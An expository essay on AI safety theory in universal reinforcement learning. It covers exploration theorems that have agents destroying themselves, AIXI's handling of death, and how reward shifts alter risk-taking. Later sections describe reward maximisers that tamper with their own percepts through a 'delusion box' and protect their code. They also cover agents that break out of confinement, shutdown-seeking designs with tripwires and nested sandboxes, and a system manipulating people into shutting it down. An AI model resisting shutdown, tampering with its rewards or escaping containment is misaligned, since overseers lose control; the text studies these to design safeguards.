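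The agent in the pit would fail a stricter criterion, sublinear regret. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent collects and the reward the best policy would have collected from the first step. If regret is sublinear, the average loss per step goes to 0. The agent in the pit loses 0.9 per step forever, so its regret is linear. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no agent can achieve sublinear regret in general environments, because of traps. For example, if the left of two doors leads to a pit in one environment and the right door does in another, an agent without further information must fail the criterion in at least one of them. Asymptotic optimality can't require the agent to avoid the pit, so it requires only good performance afterwards.

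### Three agents that keep exploring

Cohen and colleagues single out three asymptotically optimal agents: Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. We can compare them with AIXI on a single hypothesis. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step and gives a weight of 0.01 to the hypothesis that dropping an anvil on its processor brings a reward of 1 per step forever. All its other hypotheses predict zero reward after the drop. AIXI doesn't drop the anvil, because it expects only 0.01 per step afterwards, less than the 0.5 it already earns.

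A Thompson sampling agent acts on one randomly drawn environment at a time instead of averaging over hypotheses in this way. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter specify that the agent keeps each draw for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contain all but a small fraction of the discount. It then draws again from the updated weights.

With the discount 0.99^k and a fraction of 5 per cent, the effective horizon is 299 steps. Each draw has a 1 per cent chance of picking the anvil hypothesis, which makes the agent drop the anvil. The other draws don't lower the weight of this hypothesis, because only dropping the anvil can test it. After 69 draws, the agent is more likely than not to have dropped the anvil.

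The same persistence makes Thompson sampling a good learner. The true environment never loses all its weight, so the agent draws it infinitely often and becomes familiar with the best policy. If a false hypothesis predicts more reward than that policy earns, the agent eventually draws it, tests it and rejects it. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap goes to 0, and that regret is sublinear if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Cohen and colleagues class the agent as weakly asymptotically optimal.

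Tor Lattimore's BayesExp behaves like AIXI until it expects to learn enough from exploring. It calculates the greatest information gain it can expect, meaning how much new percepts would reduce its uncertainty about the environment. If this exceeds a threshold, BayesExp ignores rewards and seeks information for one effective horizon. In the anvil example, the test would settle a question with odds of 1 to 99, a gain of about 0.08 bits. The threshold falls towards 0 over time, so it eventually drops below this amount, and BayesExp makes the test if nothing else resolves the question first. Its calculation includes the information from the zeros that would refute the hypothesis, even though the agent would no longer exist to receive them.

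Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard, because BayesExp must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Like BayesExp, Inq seeks information when it explores, but it decides at random whether to explore. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to explore, and it considers expeditions of many lengths. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, and the probability of exploring goes to 0. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon is bounded, as with a discount such as 0.99^k.

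This seems to contradict Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount is computable. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) resolves the conflict by pointing out that the theorem concerns deterministic agents, while Inq chooses at random. A deterministic agent must either stop making long experiments or keep losing reward to them. A random agent can continue experimenting while the probability of an experiment shrinks. For example, an agent that presses a button at step t with probability 1/t becomes less likely to press it over time, yet with probability 1 it presses the button infinitely often.

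Simpler methods of exploration can be just as dangerous. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action it considers best, but with a small probability it picks one at random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes adding this rule to Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts the values of its own actions, because an earlier proof of Self-AIXI's optimality relied on unjustified assumptions. The agent's value then eventually comes within a margin of the best attainable, and the margin depends on how often the agent explores. But if an agent explores on 1 per cent of its steps and one of its ten actions is fatal, exploration gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking that action at each step.

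### Destruction or incapacitation

The problem extends beyond the anvil example. Cohen and colleagues show that, under fairly general conditions, no method of exploration can achieve asymptotic optimality safely. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and its environment satisfies one assumption, then with probability 1 every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

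The No Heaven assumption is that the agent's value never approaches 1, the highest possible, in the true environment. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0, a patient agent's value stays near 0.5. The assumption excludes only environments in which the agent can get close to the maximum reward on nearly every step that matters to it. An agent in such an environment could stop exploring, because no experiment could lead to anything much better. Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq keep exploring even then, so the conclusion holds for them without the assumption.

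The theorem also needs a precise notion of access. An event is accessible infinitely often if all of the following exist:

- a recognisable situation that recurs infinitely often
- a computable policy for bringing about the event
- a fixed number of steps
- a fixed probability ε above 0, such that following the policy for that many steps from that situation causes the event with at least this probability

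A hypothetical robot passes an anvil every day and could lift it and drop it on its processor in 20 steps, with at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself. If the anvil is always there, the robot's destruction is accessible infinitely often.

An event that doesn't meet this definition "becomes inaccessible", but it may still be possible. Suppose that dropping the anvil has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the robot on the first day, and that this chance halves every day after that. The chance eventually falls below any fixed ε, so destruction counts as inaccessible. A robot that drops the anvil every day still has about a 19 per cent chance of destroying itself at some point.

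#### Why the agent tries everything

The main step in the proof is the Try Everything Lemma. For any computable policy, any recognisable situation that recurs forever and any number of steps, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy from that situation for that many steps infinitely many times.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose an agent has pulled a lever 1,000 times without benefit and never pulls it again, although it keeps passing the lever. A second environment is identical to the true one until the 1,001st pull, then pays the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the guarantee of optimality must hold there too. But the agent never makes the 1,001st pull, so it has the same experiences and acts the same way in both environments. Each time it passes the lever in the second environment, the best attainable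 value is 1, but by the No Heaven assumption the agent's value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap therefore never closes, and the agent can't be strongly asymptotically optimal.

The proof starts with experiments of one step and extends the result to longer ones by induction. Suppose the agent completes all but the last step of an experiment infinitely often, but completes the whole experiment only finitely many times. It would then be one step away from permanent maximum reward infinitely often in some computable environment, which leads to the same contradiction.

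An asymptotically optimal agent must perform well in every computable environment, however implausible. It therefore can't dismiss the environment with the generous lever, even though that environment may be absurd and more failed pulls may make it look less likely. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might always be missing a great opportunity. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump, even if it also thought flying very unlikely.

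#### From trying everything to destruction

If destruction is accessible infinitely often, some computable policy leads to it with probability at least ε from a situation that keeps recurring. By the lemma, the agent keeps carrying out this policy as long as it has the opportunity. Its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to 0 as n grows. With ε = 0.1, the chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most about 1 in 38,000. So the agent is destroyed with probability 1, unless it loses access to the means of destruction.

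Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. It covers only dangers that recur regularly, meaning that the proportion of steps with a danger doesn't shrink to 0. A danger at every tenth step is regular, but one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not. The theorem leaves open whether such an agent could survive dangers that become ever rarer.

The two theorems show that no method of exploration can combine this guarantee of learning with lasting safety in an environment where the agent can always destroy itself. Neither theorem limits how long the agent might survive. An agent could meet all the conditions and operate for a billion years before destroying itself, so engineers can't use the theorems to estimate how risky a particular machine is in its first year.

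#### What "incapacitated" means

Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer destroy itself. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself, but they have in mind advanced agents in the real world, such as people or autopilots. Almost anything that gives such an agent power over its surroundings also gives it a way to destroy itself. Mental hospitals are careful even with pens, for example, because a patient could use one for suicide. Removing every such means would therefore remove most of what the agent can do.

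The theorem proves only that one event has become inaccessible, not that the loss is this great. How much else the agent loses depends on its surroundings. An agent in a well-protected computer might be unable to damage its processor but still do valuable work through a narrow channel. The loss is greatest for a robot that needs heavy tools and open access to the world.

Cohen and colleagues also deliberately leave "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts. Each definition has awkward cases, such as an agent that arranges for a copy of itself to continue on another machine after the original stops. The proof doesn't depend on the definition because it works for any event, including harm to things other than the agent. For example, the agent eventually either burns down the laboratory or loses the opportunity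 to do so.

### What ergodicity hides

Reinforcement learning theorists usually rule out permanent mistakes by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other. Exploration can then take time and reduce reward, but the agent can always recover.

Ergodicity even fixes AIXI's lack of exploration. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit and its beliefs cover only ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the current state and action. As the agent looks further ahead, more experiments become worthwhile, and none of them can ruin it.

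Cohen and colleagues argue that assuming ergodicity is more dangerous than most simplifying assumptions in engineering, because an algorithm that relies on it ignores catastrophic failure. Many other assumptions do little harm when they are slightly wrong. For example, an algorithm designed for noise with a bell-shaped distribution usually performs only a little worse on real noise. But agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments are known to fall into traps if there are any.

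Cohen and colleagues also tested the three exploring agents, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, on a 10 by 10 grid. Each cell had a 0.2 probability of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Other cells contained dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The agents' beliefs included traps from the start, with equal initial probabilities for an empty cell, a wall, a dispenser and a trap. All three agents explored until they fell into traps, and Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, outperformed them. The results are averages over 20 runs with simplified versions of the agents, which planned only six steps ahead. Because the grid had so many traps, the results are weak evidence of how soon an agent would fail in a safer place, but they show that an agent can model traps correctly and still walk into one because its method of exploration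 requires it.

### Why the theorem does not cover AIXI

The theorem applies only to asymptotically optimal agents, and Orseau proved that AIXI isn't one. Like the proof of the Try Everything Lemma, AIXI considers an environment in which the 1,001st pull of the lever brings permanent maximum reward. But it multiplies that reward by the environment's weight and compares the result with the reward it might lose by pulling. If the weight is one in a million and the pull risks a steady reward of 0.5, AIXI doesn't pull the lever and need never pull it again.

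Yudkowsky's claim that AIXI would drop an anvil on its head "at some point" is therefore much closer to the truth for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq than for AIXI. The theorem implies that those three will be destroyed or incapacitated, but no comparable theorem shows that AIXI must destroy itself.

No theorem in this area shows that AIXI is safe, either. A single experiment can be fatal, and AIXI runs it whenever its weights make the expected value high enough, as in the example with a value of 0.55. Its caution depends on the same starting weights that can make it obey a dogmatic policy or give up on a profitable action too soon. Adding exploration is the obvious way to fix those failures. Lattimore and Hutter believed that AIXI would become weakly asymptotically optimal if it explored in bursts, as an agent of theirs does. That agent starts a burst at step n with probability 1/n and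 then acts at random for about log n steps. If they are right, the modified AIXI would no longer be stuck with a bad prior, but the theorem for weakly optimal agents would apply to it.

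## What death is worth to the agent

In the calculations about risky experiments, death gave zero reward forever. This value follows from the semimeasures in AIXI's mixture if their missing probability stands for a chance of death. It stays at 0 whatever range AIXI's designers choose for the other rewards.

### Death as a missing percept

A policy assigns actions only to histories that end in a percept, so the agent can't act again until the environment has responded. If no response ever comes, the cycle of action and percept stops for good. Martin and colleagues define this as the agent's death. Its probability is the semimeasure loss, the part of the total probability that no percept receives:

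L(h, a) = 1 − Σ over e of μ(e | h, a)

Here μ is the true environment, h is the history so far and a is the latest action. Suppose that after some action a robot's camera shows a clear view with probability 0.7 and fog with probability 0.2, and that no other percept is possible. These probabilities sum to 0.9, so the loss is 0.1 and the robot has a 10 per cent chance of dying at that step.

The definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because infinitely many semimeasures have exactly those losses. A semimeasure can describe a machine with a constant 1 per cent risk of death per step, or one that is safe until it touches a certain wire. But the definition covers only a complete end of experience. A robot that loses an arm, or whose processor starts to make errors, still receives percepts and therefore counts as alive.

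### The equivalent death-state

Death can also be a death-state, which the agent can't leave and in which it receives the same percept at every step. Its actions there have no effect, so the observation in that percept doesn't matter, but the reward determines how far the agent will go to avoid or reach the death-state.

To connect the two definitions, Martin and colleagues turn any environment μ into a companion environment μ′ with a death-state:

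- μ′ has one additional percept, the death-percept, with a reward of 0.
- Every ordinary percept has the same probability in μ′ as in μ.
- The death-percept receives the probability that is missing in μ.
- Once the death-percept has occurred, it occurs at every later step with probability 1.

The probabilities in μ′ always sum to 1, so μ′ is a proper measure. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy nevertheless has the same value in μ′ as in μ. A policy's value is a sum over future steps and possible percepts, where each term is the product of a discount, a reward and a probability. The terms for steps at which the agent is alive are the same in both environments. Only μ′ has terms for steps at which the agent is dead, and they don't change the sum because their reward is 0.

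An example from Wyeth and Hutter shows the theorem at work. In an environment they call "perilous", action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the interaction before the payment arrives. The discount is 2^(−t). An agent that always takes action 1 has a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. For an agent that always takes action 2, the reward at step t counts only if the agent has survived t coin tosses, so its value is

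2 · (1/2 · 1/2) + 2 · (1/4 · 1/4) + 2 · (1/8 · 1/8) + … = 2/3.

If we add a death-state to this environment, the sum gains only zeros and remains 2/3.

The theorem confirms the AIXI specialist's claim that a permanent black screen with a fixed reward is the same as an end of observations, but only if that reward is 0. For an agent that receives 0.1 per step, a permanent black screen with a reward of 0.3 per step would be much better than death.

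Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without any explicit representation of it. An engineer who inspected the agent's reward settings would find no value for death, although the agent acts as if there were one.

### Whether AIXI expects its percepts to end

Bensinger denies that AIXI can reason about death in this way. In his dialogue, Xia proposes adding a 2, meaning death, to the alphabet of 0 and 1 that AIXI's hypotheses use, and deleting every hypothesis in which anything but a 2 follows a 2. Alternatively, the hypotheses could include machines that halt. Bensinger answers that a machine with a halting rule is more complicated than one without, and that nothing in the agent's experience has required such a rule. For any program that prints the agent's record and then a string of death symbols, he expects a simpler one that prints the same record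 and then continues its pattern.

Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor might well expect 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger replies that a change from 2 to 0 is mild compared with the numbers ending altogether, and that a robot's memories before it reaches a cliff contain no such countdown, only ups and downs in which every punishment has eventually stopped. He compares the agent to a person who keeps getting burned and cut in strange ways while trying to make toast, and who would hardly conclude that the next attempt will end the universe.

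In a later comment under the post, Wyeth corrected one of the premises. AIXI's mixture includes histories that end even without halting machines, because some of its programs loop forever without producing more output. Wyeth added that the probability of an ending approaches zero in the long run, but an ending could still be the most plausible hypothesis in some cases.

Wyeth's correction settles whether AIXI's mixture contains endings, but not how much weight they have after a given history. On that question Bensinger's argument has some force, though less than he claims, because he assumes that a program needs a special rule to stop. Two programs could simulate the same room and the same robot. A "waiting" program pauses until the simulated camera delivers a new image, then prints it. A "clocked" program prints the contents of the camera's memory at every clock tick. They make identical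 predictions until an anvil crushes the robot. The camera then delivers no more images, so the waiting program waits forever, while the clocked program keeps printing whatever is left in the camera's memory. Neither has a rule about death, and which of them is shorter depends on the reference computer and the details of the simulation.

Even if programs that predict an ending are longer, AIXI may still avoid the anvil. Suppose it earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and only two programs matter to its choice. One predicts that its percepts, and so its rewards, will end when the anvil falls. The other is d bits shorter and predicts that they will continue. If the shorter program predicts the same reward of 0.5 after the impact, AIXI doesn't drop the anvil, however large d is, because even a tiny weight on the ending makes the drop worth less than 0.5. If the shorter program predicts 0.6 instead,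 the choice depends on d. With d = 2, the ending has a weight of 1/5 and the drop is worth 0.48, so AIXI doesn't drop the anvil. With d = 3, the weight falls to 1/9 and the drop is worth about 0.53, so it does.

Xia also suggests that AIXI already treats the end of its planning horizon as a kind of death, since it ignores any reward after that point. Bensinger rejects this because the programmers fix the horizon in advance, whereas an accident can destroy the agent at any time. The horizon is also equally far away whichever action the agent takes, so it gives no reason to prefer a safe action to a fatal one.

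In the discussion under the post, Bensinger also objects that a halting program predicts the end of everything, not a world that continues without AIXI. This doesn't affect AIXI's choices, because AIXI counts only the rewards it receives, and it receives none in either case. The difference would matter to an agent that cared about the world after its own death.

### Avoiding death and seeking it

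Martin and colleagues separate the effect of rewards from the problems of learning by considering AIμ, an agent that knows the true environment μ from the start and takes the action with the highest value. They assume that in every situation at least one action has a nonzero value, because otherwise the agent has nothing to decide.

An action that leads to certain death has a value of 0. The recursive formula for an action's value multiplies the reward and future value of each possible percept by the probability of that percept, and after a fatal action all these probabilities are 0.

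If no reward is negative, AIμ never takes an action that leads to certain, immediate death. By assumption, some action has a value other than 0, and this value must be positive because no reward is negative. The fatal action has a value of 0, so it doesn't have the highest value.

If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, AIμ takes the fatal action. That action has value 0, while any action that might produce another percept has a negative value, because every reward it could lead to is negative.

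The theorem about non-negative rewards covers only certain death, so an agent with a low reward may still take a large risk, such as modifying its hardware despite a 70 per cent chance of death. The theorem about negative rewards applies only if every reward is below zero. If rewards range from −1 to 0 and the agent can receive 0 at every step, it has no preference between that life and death.

When rewards can have either sign, neither theorem applies to every situation. AIμ then compares the expected discounted reward of its best available future with 0, the value of death, and accepts certain death if that expected reward is negative. Martin and colleagues begin their paper with a similar claim about people from David Hume's essay on suicide, that age, sickness or misfortune can make life worse than annihilation.

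AIXI, unlike AIμ, has to estimate the probability of death from its experience, and its estimate can fall as it survives more dangers.

### One choice under shifted rewards

Suppose that an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.5 per step forever, or leap across a gap. With probability p it lands safely and earns 1 per step forever. Otherwise it dies. Now the designers add a constant c to every reward, which looks like a harmless change of units. The agent leaps if

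p · (1 + c) > 0.5 + c.

For any c above −1, we can divide both sides by 1 + c, so the agent leaps if p exceeds (0.5 + c)/(1 + c).

| Constant c | Reward for staying | Reward after a safe landing | When the agent leaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.5 | 10 | if p is above 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | if p is above 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | if p is above 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | if p is above 0 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 0 | always |

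The gap, the odds and the difference between the two rewards are the same in every row. At c = 9, the agent refuses a leap with a 90 per cent chance of success. At c = −1, it would leap even if it were certain to fall, because death and a safe landing are both worth 0, while staying is worth −0.5.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, adding a constant c to every reward does not change how policies rank. The probabilities always sum to 1, so the agent receives the extra c at every future step whatever it does, and the normalized value of every policy rises by c. With a semimeasure, the agent receives c only while it lives. The value of a policy then rises by c · S, where S is the discounted share of the future the agent expects to live through. In the example, S is 1 for staying and p for leaping. A positive c therefore rewards survival, and a negative c penalizes it. Multiplying all rewards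 by a positive number does not change the ranking, because the value of death remains 0 and all other values change in proportion.

The designers could make the shift harmless by adding an explicit death-state and shifting its reward too. A fatal leap would then be worth c, so the agent would leap if p(1 + c) + (1 − p)c > 0.5 + c, which simplifies to p > 0.5 for every c. They could also set the death reward far below all the others as a punishment.

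Solomonoff's rescaling also removes the effect of the shift, but it makes the agent ignore the risk of death. After a leap, the only possible percepts are those of a safe landing, so rescaling raises their total probability from p to 1. The agent then leaps whenever p is above 0, whatever c is.

The designers also can't use the shift to make an agent indifferent to death in general. The agent has no preference between staying and leaping when c = (0.5 − p)/(p − 1), which is 0.25 for p = 0.6 and 4 for p = 0.9. A constant that makes the agent indifferent in one choice therefore makes it too cautious or too reckless in another.

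### Semimeasure loss as ignorance

All these results treat the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability and death tend to coincide. A program in AIXI's mixture that enters an endless loop may have failed as a predictor while the real environment carries on. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next instead.

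On this reading, a semimeasure represents a set of probability distributions, called a credal set. In the example of the robot's camera, the set contains every distribution that gives a clear view a probability of at least 0.7 and fog at least 0.2. The agent has no opinion about how the remaining 0.1 is divided between them. To choose an action, it needs a rule for dealing with such a set. Wyeth and Hutter examine the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value. In this setting, it equals the lowest expected value under any distribution in the set, so an agent that uses it assumes the worst wherever it is ignorant.

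If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, which is worth the same as death. The ignorance reading therefore gives every policy its usual value, so agents with rewards from 0 to 1 behave identically under both readings.

With other rewards, they don't. In the perilous environment, the only rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation pays 1 forever. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the value of always taking action 2 is then higher than its usual value of 2/3. If we call the new value V, the first step gives

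V = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (1 + V/2),

where the first term stands for the missing percept and the second for survival, and so V = 4/3. Always taking action 1 is still worth 1. An agent that assumes the worst thus takes the very action that an agent expecting death avoids, because the worst it can imagine is a steady reward of 1.

The reading also changes the results about shifted rewards. Suppose the possible rewards in the leap example range from c to 1 + c. The agent then treats a missing percept as a reward of c forever, so it leaps only if p is above 0.5, whatever c is. If rewards range from −1 to 0, the agent treats a missing percept as a reward of −1 forever, so it avoids the actions that AIμ would take in order to die.

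Computability gives some support to the ignorance reading. If we can approximate the environment and the rewards from below, we can also approximate the worst-case value from below, but we generally can't do this for the usual value when some rewards are negative. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory, though, and concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. Someone might still find a well-founded way to redistribute the missing probability, as Solomonoff tried to do.

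This dispute about interpretation doesn't change the behaviour of an agent that uses the recursive formula. The formula gives a missing percept a value of 0, so the agent seeks certain death when all rewards are negative, even if the missing probability in its mixture comes from programs that only failed to predict. The ignorance reading is a reason to define a different agent. Wyeth and Hutter also generalise AIXI so that it can pursue goals other than reward. Under the death reading, the designers of such an agent must choose a value for every history that ends early, which could be 0 or any other number.

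### A reward maximiser that protects its own code

AIXI's code is out of reach of its environment. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI but without this protection. These agents' code is part of the environment, where other things can read and overwrite it. An outside device with unlimited speed runs whatever code it finds there. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that other code can replace its own.

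Ring and Orseau also give their agents a "delusion box", which alters percepts before they reach the agent, using a program the agent supplies. The box represents any shortcut an intelligent system might use to tamper with its own inputs. A reward maximiser programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It starts doing this, at the latest, when it assigns a probability above 1/(2 − r) to the box's existence, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. This threshold is two thirds for r = 0.5 and about 0.91 for r = 0.9.

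From then on, only the loss of its code can reduce the agent's reward. Ring and Orseau compare it with a survival agent, whose sole aim is to keep its original code. They argue that an optimal reward maximiser behaves in exactly the same way under the following conditions:

- The agent knows its environment and has nothing to learn.
- Only one other code can replace its own, that of a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to report 0.
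- The agent can still see what is happening in the outside world while it uses the box.

The reward is then 1 when the original code is intact and 0 when it isn't. The survival agent's goal has the same values in the same situations, so both agents have the same best plan.

Ring and Orseau support this statement with an argument rather than a formal proof, and they expect something similar to hold more widely and for agents that learn. The result also depends on the reward range. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the agent could give itself at most 0, and the simpleton would also receive 0, so the reward maximiser would gain nothing by protecting its code.

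Like AIXI, the survival agent can stop exploring too early. Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which one action deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the survival agent considers this environment probable enough, it never tries the action again, even if the action would later help it survive.

Agents can avoid death for different reasons. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites experiments with curiosity-driven agents in computer games. Death only sent these agents back to the beginning of the game, but they avoided it because the beginning had become too familiar. Death had a low value for them because of what came after it, as in an environment with an explicit death-state.

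### Negative rewards as a tripwire

A system that values its own survival may resist being switched off. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards to prevent this. A tripwire is a mechanism that shuts down a system when it does something dangerous or acquires a dangerous ability. Designers normally have to specify the trigger in advance, and Martin and colleagues doubt that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent. An agent with only negative rewards needs no such condition. While it is too weak to destroy itself, it tries to bring its rewards as close to 0 as possible. Once it is capable enough, it ends its own operation instead of improving itself towards superintelligence.

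They call the proposal tentative. A suicidal agent is dangerous in itself, and they see a significant design challenge in giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself.

The agent will try harder to escape if its rewards are more negative. Suppose that it receives −0.1 per step for good work, and that it can reach certain death by breaking out, during which it receives −1 per step. With the discount 0.99^k, a breakout of n steps has a value of −(1 − 0.99^n), so the agent attempts it if it takes at most 10 steps. If the operators reduce its reward to −0.5 because its work is poor, it will attempt a breakout of up to 68 steps. Punishing bad work therefore gives it a stronger reason to break out.

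The theorem about negative rewards assumes that the agent can recognise a fatal action, but AIXI is uncertain about which actions would end its percepts. Suppose it receives −0.5 per step and can press an off-switch without losing any reward. It will press if it gives any weight to the hypothesis that pressing ends its percepts, provided that pressing would otherwise change nothing. If it must first endure 20 steps at −1, that weight must exceed about 22 per cent. An AIXI that gives endings too little weight to avoid the anvil may also give them too little weight to seek the switch, so the tripwire may fail when reaching it takes effort.

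In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop the idea for AI systems in general. They propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, in environments where they can't reach this goal too easily. For example, designers worried about hacking could lock an off-switch in a safe protected by cryptographic codes. A system that can't hack would do useful work for its operators in exchange for access to the switch. A system that learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down before it used the skill against anyone.

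Goldstein and Robinson argue that the goal of being shut down is easier to define than human flourishing and gives a system less reason to take endless precautions. A system with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure that it has made them, so it may go on counting and producing. A system with the goal of being shut down can be certain that it hasn't succeeded while it is still thinking, and once it is shut down, it can't do anything more.

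Goldstein and Robinson suggest training a system by giving it a large reward whenever it presses an off-switch. But the system might come to value pressing the switch itself, and then disable the mechanism behind it so that it could keep pressing. They therefore mention Martin and colleagues' negative rewards as a possible way to build the goal of shutting down more deeply into the learning process. An agent that receives negative rewards has no use for a switch that doesn't shut it down, because the negative rewards continue.

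A system whose goal is to be shut down might still kill many people while destroying itself if it had access to a bomb. It might also try to destroy its copies if it regarded them as part of itself. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues objected that such a system would manipulate people into shutting it down. If operators switch off systems that misbehave, for instance, it could achieve its goal by misbehaving. Goldstein and Robinson consider this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

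Conitzer makes shutdown the system's primary goal and useful work a secondary one, which it pursues for as long as it can't reach the first. He imagines two nested sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can affect. The outer sandbox is as strong as the designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability lets the system escape it and reach a simple, reliable off-switch just outside. If designers fear that the system might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a website that opens the inner sandbox as soon as the system visits it. If they fear that it might manipulate people, they can provide puzzles about human thinking that are easier than actual manipulation and open the inner sandbox when solved.

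This design answers part of the caveat about a safe mode of self-destruction, because the system's easiest way to shut down is also the least harmful. It depends on the designers foreseeing every dangerous skill and providing an exit for it. Conitzer also doubts that people would use the design with restraint. When a system shuts itself down, its owners lose its services, so they may strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system. Each time they do this, a more capable system can keep running, until one can do serious harm before it finds the switch. He also worries that a system might run for so long without reaching the switch that people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, before it works out how to shut itself down.

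## What survival teaches the agent about danger

AIXI's caution depends partly on the probability it assigns to its percepts ending. It updates this probability only when a percept arrives, so if death is defined as the absence of a percept, AIXI never acts on a history that contains its own death. Adding an explicit death-state doesn't help, because the agent's actions no longer have any effect by the time it receives the death-percept. AIXI can learn from accidents to other machines, but its only direct evidence about its own death is that it hasn't happened yet.

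Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about what AIXI infers from this. The simplest is about safe environments, where the chance of death is 0 after every history. If the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. The estimate starts above 0 because some programs in the mixture stop producing percepts. A program that predicts an ending at step 100, for example, loses all its weight when the 100th percept arrives. In the long run, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept approach the true ones, which sum to 1. The estimated chance of death is the amount by which AIXI's probabilities fall short of 1, so it goes to 0.

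### The safe twin of a risky environment

An environment is risky if at least one history in it carries a chance of death. Solomonoff's rescaling turns a risky environment μ into a safe twin, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never kills the agent:

μ_norm(e | h, a) = μ(e | h, a) / (1 − L(h, a))

L is the chance of death at that step. For the robot's camera, the twin raises the probability of a clear view from 0.7 to about 0.78 and of fog from 0.2 to about 0.22.

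The twin assigns every percept the agent receives at least as high a probability as μ does. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of μ against its twin by 1 − L at each step, so the odds can only fall or stay the same. Martin and colleagues prove this for any agent whose mixture contains both environments. AIXI's mixture contains the twin of every computable risky environment, because a program that computes μ needs only a few more instructions to rescale the result.

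Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at every step, and the agent starts with equal weights on this environment and its twin. After the agent survives n steps, the odds for the risky environment are 0.9ⁿ to 1.

| Steps survived | Odds for the risky environment | Agent's estimate of the risk at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.1% |
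| 44 | 0.0097 | 0.1% |

The true risk is 10 per cent throughout. After 44 steps, the agent underestimates it by a factor of about 100.

But 0.9⁴⁴ is also the agent's chance of surviving 44 steps, so only about 1 in 100 agents in the risky environment ever becomes this confident. If the risk varies from step to step, the chance that survival ever reduces the odds by a factor of k is still at most 1/k.

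The starting weights need not be equal. If the safe hypothesis takes 20 more bits to describe, its starting weight is about a million times smaller, and an agent facing a 10 per cent risk at each step must survive 132 steps before the two weights are equal.

### What "with probability 1" means

The third theorem extends this to the whole mixture. If the true environment is computable and risky, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step goes to 0 with probability 1 for any sequence of actions. Martin and colleagues note that the proof relies on AIXI's complexity-based weights, while the other two theorems also hold for other mixtures.

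The phrase "with probability 1" is a problem here because an agent with a constant 10 per cent risk of dying at each step is certain to die eventually. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure corresponds to one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories together. Each finite history receives the probability that the percepts stop exactly there, and the infinite histories share the rest. With a constant 10 per cent risk, the percepts stop after exactly n steps with probability 0.9ⁿ × 0.1. These probabilities sum to 1, so the infinite histories have total probability 0, whether or not AIXI's estimate reaches 0 on them.

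The proof has the same weakness. Martin and colleagues add up the expected squared differences between AIXI's predictions and the twin's over all steps. If the percepts come from the twin, the sum is at most ln 2 · K(μ_norm), which is finite. No history is more probable under the true environment than under the twin, so the sum is also finite under the true environment, and they conclude that the differences go to 0 there.

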